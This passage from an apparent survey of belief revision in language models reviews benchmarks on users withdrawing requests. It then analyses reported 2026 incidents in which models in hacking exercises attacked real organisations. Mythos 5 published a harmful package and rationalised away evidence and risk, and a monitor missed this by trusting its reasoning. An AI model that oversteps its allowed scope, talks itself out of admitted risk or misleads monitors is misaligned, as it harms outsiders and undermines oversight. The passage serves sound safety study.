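Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, aimed more directly at withdrawn wishes. In their benchmark, IntentFlux, a simulated user states values that she later replaces and adds requirements that she later drops. They kept a dropped requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end the user asks for the answer without repeating what she now wants. The three levels allow up to one, three or five replaced values for each requirement, and as many dropped requirements. The table gives the share of 125 tasks that each model got completely right:

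| Model | Final request in one turn | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
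| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Every model did much worse, losing 34 to 45 percentage points at the hardest level. More changes also make the conversation longer, which might itself hurt performance, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B. The user gave her final request in the first turn and then only confirmed in each later turn that nothing had changed. Length alone explains little of the loss. On a scale that gives partial credit, the model scored 0.778 with the request in a single turn, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in conversations of the same length with changes.

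Mathematics is an exception. The model scored 0.952 in a single turn and 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation, so the extra turns caused the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing too early. Tack and colleagues used a different model and different conversations, but the result suggests that some of GPT-5.5's loss in mathematics may also have come from the extra turns.

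The control shows that changing the requirements lowers performance, but not that the model was still following the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that agents often left a deleted requirement out of the final answer. In tasks that require the model to call a program with the right inputs, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong place, which means the agent used the correction but applied it incorrectly.

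A user can reduce the problem by repeating her complete request at the end. On 100 tasks where Qwen3.5-122B acted as a live assistant (for deliveries and travel, among other things), its average score was 0.697 when the request didn't change, 0.594 when it did, and 0.720 when the user changed it and then repeated it in full. The model fully completed 19% of the tasks in all three conditions, so the repetition only recovered partial credit. Even so, an agent could easily write out what it thinks the user wants and have her check the list before it deletes anything.

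The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were not tested and may do better. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, scores after six changes improved in search (34%, 50% and 57%) but not in mathematics (82.0%, 83.0% and 80.5%).

### Interrupting an agent at work

The tests so far mostly required the model to get its last answer right. An agent partway through a task on a website has also made changes along the way. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 web tasks, normally 60% of the way through, with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a detail.

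Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six, completed about 55% of the tasks after an addition, 54% after a correction and 52% after a withdrawal. Zou and colleagues never gave an agent the full request at the start, so we can't tell how many of the failures were due to the interruption and how many to the difficulty of the tasks. When they ran the agents without the message announcing the change, Opus completed 13%, 2% and 30% of the same tasks, judged by what the user finally wanted. Every message was supposed to be essential, yet Opus succeeded on nearly a third of the withdrawal tasks without learning that the user had dropped a requirement. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of its ability to withdraw one.

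One transcript shows how an agent can accept new information and still act on the old. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university. The agent assumed she would start in the city centre and entered that on a map site. She then wrote that she would start from Randyland, a museum. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form, recalculated the route on the site and then answered. Revising the agent's beliefs was not enough to withdraw the assumption, because the old starting point was also entered on the web page.

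Opus did better with late interruptions, completing 47% of the tasks when the message arrived a fifth of the way through and 57% when it arrived four-fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models did worse with late messages because they had more outdated work to repair. That is plausible, but the supporting table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 identical results on every website at three of the four interruption points. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs checking.

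### Early guesses or silent users?

Researchers disagree about why models lose track of a request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which prompted much of this work in 2025, Laban and colleagues split complete tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. They blamed the models for guessing at missing details early in the conversation and then sticking to those guesses.

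Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that models guess early but consider this reasonable. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model given half a request offers a provisional answer that would suit a typical user. The simulated user in these tests doesn't object to a wrong guess and just supplies the next piece of the task, which the model treats as approval. On this view, the failure comes from the gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and a larger model won't close it.

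In the terms used for the tidying agent, the model assumes by default that a guess was right if the user doesn't object to it. That default is sensible with a principal who reads every draft and says what is wrong with it, but bad with one who skims the draft and moves on to her next point. An agent therefore has to learn which kind of principal it has.

Liu and colleagues therefore put a second model, a *mediator*, between user and assistant. It rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, and the assistant works from that alone. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote from five failed conversations per task, each paired with the complete request that would have succeeded. Averaged over four kinds of task, GPT-5.2 scored about 91% with the complete request, 48.5% with the request in pieces and 72.6% with the mediator. The corresponding scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, a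 model that reasons before answering, were 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9%.

They also argue theoretically that no amount of reasoning or scale can solve the problem, because the user has left out information that the model needs. This argument holds for the early turns, but it can't explain a wrong answer at the end, since by then the user has revealed every piece of the original request. The mediator's success confirms that the conversation contained most of what was needed, because the mediator had only the conversation and some general rules to work from.

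What the mediator leaves out may matter more. Under one of the rules that Liu and colleagues print, it must use only what the user said and ignore the assistant's earlier responses. This removes the early guesses that Laban and colleagues blamed, so the experiment fits their diagnosis rather well, although it was meant to refute it. Liu and colleagues have good evidence against the simpler idea that models forget. Giving GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieves earlier facts raised its score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, compared with 73.9% for the mediator.

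Silent users can't be the whole explanation either, because in IntentFlux the user announces every change and the models' performance still drops a lot. But that user corrects her own earlier wishes, not the model's guesses about them. Settling the dispute would require running the same conversations with a user who objects to wrong guesses and with one who doesn't. Liu and colleagues would be largely right if the drop disappeared with the user who objects, but if the model kept its guess even after her objection, the problem would lie in the model.

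### Deleting what depended on a withdrawn wish

Zhang and colleagues also built a remedy, StateForge. After each message from the user, a model called the *tracker* updates a list of what she currently wants. The list separates her stated requirements from conclusions the system has derived from them. When she withdraws or replaces a requirement, the tracker deletes it and everything derived from it, much as a truth maintenance system would drop the plan to buy a plotting program along with the chart. The assistant then receives the full conversation, with the list inserted just before the user's latest message. A final check makes sure the answer has the right format.

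The results for Qwen3.5-122B at the middle level of difficulty were:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final request in a single turn | 0.778 |
| Conversation and the true final request | 0.549 |
| Conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation, compacted by another tool | 0.392 |
| Conversation alone | 0.367 |
| Conversation with a running summary | 0.354 |

(The 0.367 is for the same model that scored 0.469 in the experiment on length. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is safest to compare scores only within one experiment.)

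This model's performance falls by 0.411 in all when the user changes their mind. StateForge recovers 0.100 of that (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171), and a perfect list would recover another 0.082. The remaining 0.229, more than half of the loss, persists even when the model has a correct statement of what the user wants. Tack and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale. Restating the true request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after two switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached in a single turn.

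So a model can be given the right request and still go wrong because of the earlier conversation. The control makes length an unlikely cause. The earlier wishes or the model's own earlier answers are more likely causes, but these experiments don't separate them. In the theories of belief revision described so far, an agent has nothing further to do once it has the right beliefs, whereas a language model still has its old ones in its context when it writes the answer.

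One remedy is to discard the conversation and start again from the final request, as the mediator does. This works if the request is accurate and the agent has only been talking. An agent halfway through a job also needs to know which files it has moved and whom it has emailed, so it would have to keep a record of its actions while discarding its old reasoning.

It is also unclear whether StateForge works because it deletes derived conclusions. In a rerun, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods that had the model recap the conversation, using as many calls and as much text as StateForge. StateForge scored 0.428, and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441. With 125 tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Deleting conclusions that rested on a withdrawn wish is still sensible, but this experiment gives no evidence that it works better than a careful recap.

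A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, although trackers with 2 and 4 billion did clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter assistant to keep track by itself. Its score in changing conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461, but its score on single-turn requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

### Testing a single postulate

A model's accuracy at withdrawing conclusions doesn't show whether it obeys the KLM postulates. A classical reasoner never withdraws a conclusion, so it would fail every one of these tests, yet classical consequence satisfies all the rules of system P, and rational monotony too. A model that still expects d after learning h has made a mistake about holds, but t |~ d and t ∧ h |~ d are compatible with every postulate. Conversely, a model could correctly drop d whenever it learns of a hold and still violate Cautious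 Monotony, by also dropping d when the principal confirms that she would like a summary.

Of the studies described here, Kirkpatrick and Sterken's comes closest to testing individual rules. One of their patterns goes from "birds fly" to "white birds fly". This resembles rational monotony but omits its second condition, that the reasoner hasn't already concluded that birds are normally not white. Another pattern has the premises that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly. A model that still infers that Tweety flies has contradicted a premise, which is a more basic failure than breaking cautious monotony.

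A proper test of Cautious Monotony would compare a model's answers with each other and not with an answer key. Using a fresh conversation for each question, an experimenter could proceed like this:

1. Describe the request to tidy and ask whether the principal wants the drafts deleted.
2. Describe the same request and ask whether she wants a summary.
3. Describe the request, add that she wants a summary, and ask whether she wants the drafts deleted.

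If the model answers yes, yes and no, it has violated the rule, whatever she really wants. If it answers no to either of the first two questions, the rule doesn't apply, so the case doesn't test whether the model follows it. The third description should state her wish as a fact and not quote her, because a quotation would add the information that she said it. To test rational monotony, the experimenter would replace the summary with a fact that the model hasn't ruled out, such as the day of the week, and would need another question to check that the model hasn't ruled it out.

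A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the experimenter has to ask each question many times and decide what share of yeses counts as a conclusion. This is an acceptance rule with a threshold, and such a rule can violate Cautious Monotony when the share of yeses falls only from 90% to 89%. Only a large drop would be good evidence that the model itself violates Cautious Monotony.

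## What happens when an agent keeps a false belief about its task?

In those tests, a model that kept a defeated conclusion only got an answer wrong. In 2026, several models acted on false beliefs about their task and broke into the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three such cases. They happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure what its models can do, so it ran them without the safeguards it adds to released products.

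The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The six runs involved three organisations in total.

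The models began with the reasonable default that if a prompt describes a network as closed, anything an agent can reach from it is normally part of the exercise. The prompt could define the task, but its description of the network was only evidence and could be wrong.

### What the three models concluded

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user at a fictional company. It failed to find the name inside the exercise, then came across the live website of a real company with nearly the same name. In all four runs where this happened, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the site was real. It continued the attack each time, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

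So Opus 4.7 gave up the belief that the site was simulated but kept the belief that it was a permitted target. AGM allows this because the second belief is consistent with the new evidence. A truth maintenance system would have checked what else supported that belief. The model's other reasons were that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the names matched. But two companies can easily share a name, and being able to reach a site suggests permission only if the network is closed. Finding a real website there showed that the network wasn't closed, which made it an undercutting defeater for the inference from access to permission.

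Claude Mythos 5 tried to win its exercise by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Early on, it noticed signs of the real internet and wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this doubt because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. It never revised this belief, and when automated scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model went on to access a security company's data.

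An agent that believes it is in a simulation can fit almost any observation to that belief, because a good enough simulation looks just like the real internet. Anthropic points out that simulated exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. But weak evidence adds up if the agent carries its updated belief forward. Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to being on the real internet, then sees three independent signs, each three times as likely there as in a simulation. The first sign raises the probability to about 14%, and all three raise it to about 59%. An agent that explains away each sign and returns to 5% before the next one never gets past about 14%.

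The third model, an unreleased research model, lost its target partway through because the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target online and tested whether the internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, and broke into a system that it took for another competitor's target. It revised its belief only later, when it saw a real company's name, and then declared the system out of scope and stopped.

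In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped, but warned that these were isolated cases and not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different task and saw different evidence, so the differences in behaviour may be due as much to the situations as to the models.

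### Anthropic corrects its account

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew part of this explanation. Anthropic now thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however justified continuing, and had been reckless, willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

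It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it eventually broke into an outside system. It never called the environment a simulation in its written reasoning. It mostly assumed that whatever it found was part of the exercise, so a model can make this mistake without any false belief about whether the internet is real.

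To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run, one at a time, and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. This resembles the confirmation bias that Sadhu and colleagues measured in *DERELAB*, but the gap between these figures probably overstates the bias. The copies saw each output without the earlier context, so they lacked the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. They were also asked directly whether the system was real, a question the original run ignored 27% of the time. The figures for the research model are easier to interpret because they come from a period when it was explicitly weighing that question.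 It read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies read 66% that way.

Anthropic also altered the transcripts at important moments and had the models continue from there. For two of the models, the results were:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | none | acted against the real site in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
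| Opus 4.7 | a notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | a message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | none | stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | the company made to look fictional | 0% |
| Research model | an inserted thought that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Research model | an inserted thought that the situation was real | 100% |

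Opus 4.7 already accepted that the site was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. The important question was whether it had permission, which it raised in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. The model could withdraw its conclusion, but only after someone asked for the reason behind it.

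The research model's results make what happened in July less encouraging, because they suggest that the agent stopped partly by luck. It might still have stopped later in most cases. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

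### Does the belief control the action?

Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added signs that the registry was real. The share of reruns in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. A failure to revise its belief can't fully explain its behavior, since it expressed doubt much more often but went ahead just as often.

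However, "might be real" is a weaker claim than "is real". When a line in the output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its stated belief apparently affected its actions only when there was almost no room for doubt, but a much lower probability that the host was real should have been enough to stop it. A 5% chance that the principal wanted her drafts meant that deleting them wasn't worth the risk, and the same reasoning applies even more strongly to attacking strangers.

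Mythos 5 once estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The questioner asked why it was proceeding when it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target. The model replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less, though it had received no new evidence about the target. Across all the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and then had to explain why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

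Habit may be part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the message. Nothing in those turns cancelled the message, and in logics of nonmonotonic consequence (|~), a premise doesn't weaken just because the agent has since done something else.

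These experiments have several weaknesses. Models don't always write down everything that influences them, and their answers varied with the wording of the question. A rerun also begins with the misconduct already in the transcript, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the tools' output showed signs of "this is real". The tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts.

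The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in a separate July 2026 exercise, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project but did no real-world harm.

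Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is the best evidence that its stated beliefs didn't govern its actions. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers either let the model continue or asked it about the harm, so the attack and the admission seem to come from separate continuations. The newspaper also reports that the attack rate didn't fall when a summary of the model's earlier work made clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. An equally plain statement did stop the original attack in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks differed, and the model may give less weight to a sentence in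 a summary than to a line in the latest output.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was especially prominent in Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

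METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, with access to transcripts and staff. Two of its later publications deal with other matters and provide no independent check on Anthropic's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that risk report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from its investigation of the incidents.

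### When may goals influence beliefs?

An agent that lowers a probability because it stands in the way of a plan seems to be engaging in the wishful thinking that Thomason's logic is designed to prevent. This differs from simply failing to revise a belief, which needn't involve the agent's goals. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) argue in *The role of goals in belief selection* that goals may still help an agent choose between beliefs that the evidence supports equally.

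In one example, a politician believes that a liberal policy reduces unemployment, that public spending does too, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that a liberal policy won't get him re-elected. He must give up either the first belief or the third, and has no evidence to favour either. He would love the first to be true, but keeping it for that reason would be wishful thinking. If he keeps the third, he will increase spending, which will get him re-elected if that belief is true. If it is false, he would have lost anyway. If he cares only about re-election, he should keep the third belief, because doing so is never worse for him and may be better.

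Boella and colleagues also define wishful thinking formally, as choosing the set of beliefs whose best possible outcome beats that of any other set. But under this rule the politician also keeps the third belief, so the rule doesn't distinguish wishful thinking from the choice they recommend. Their informal test, whether a choice does at least as well as the alternatives whichever belief is true, is more useful, but it assumes that what one believes doesn't affect which belief is true.

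For an agent deciding whether to publish a package, the options are:

| What the agent assumes | If the registry is simulated | If the registry is real |
|---|---|---|
| It is simulated, so the agent publishes | may capture the flag | harms outsiders |
| It is real, so the agent stops | misses the flag | harms nobody |

If an agent's only goal is to capture the flag, it never does worse by assuming it is in a simulation and may do better, so the test favours that assumption. Once harm to outsiders also counts, neither assumption is best in both columns, and the agent's goals no longer give it a reason to believe it is in a simulation. An agent whose only goal was the task could therefore follow the rule correctly and still reach Mythos 5's conclusion. The rule didn't apply to Mythos 5, though, because the evidence wasn't evenly balanced.

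The agent may also be able to stop and report that it can't tell, without adopting either belief. Anthropic reran the research model's transcript with a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that the lack of an option to quit contributed to the attack, but not that it changed what the model believed. To detect wishful thinking, an experimenter would have to keep the evidence fixed, add the option to quit, and count how often the model still called the internet simulated.

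Anthropic suggests a possible cause other than wishful thinking. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This could explain why Mythos 5 was slow to revise its belief, but not why it lowered its estimate when someone asked it to justify its actions. Anthropic looked for a root cause in training but didn't find a definitive one.

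In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models did so only when they described the environment as simulated, which it was. The result therefore can't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

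A false belief can also mislead whoever is checking the agent. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.
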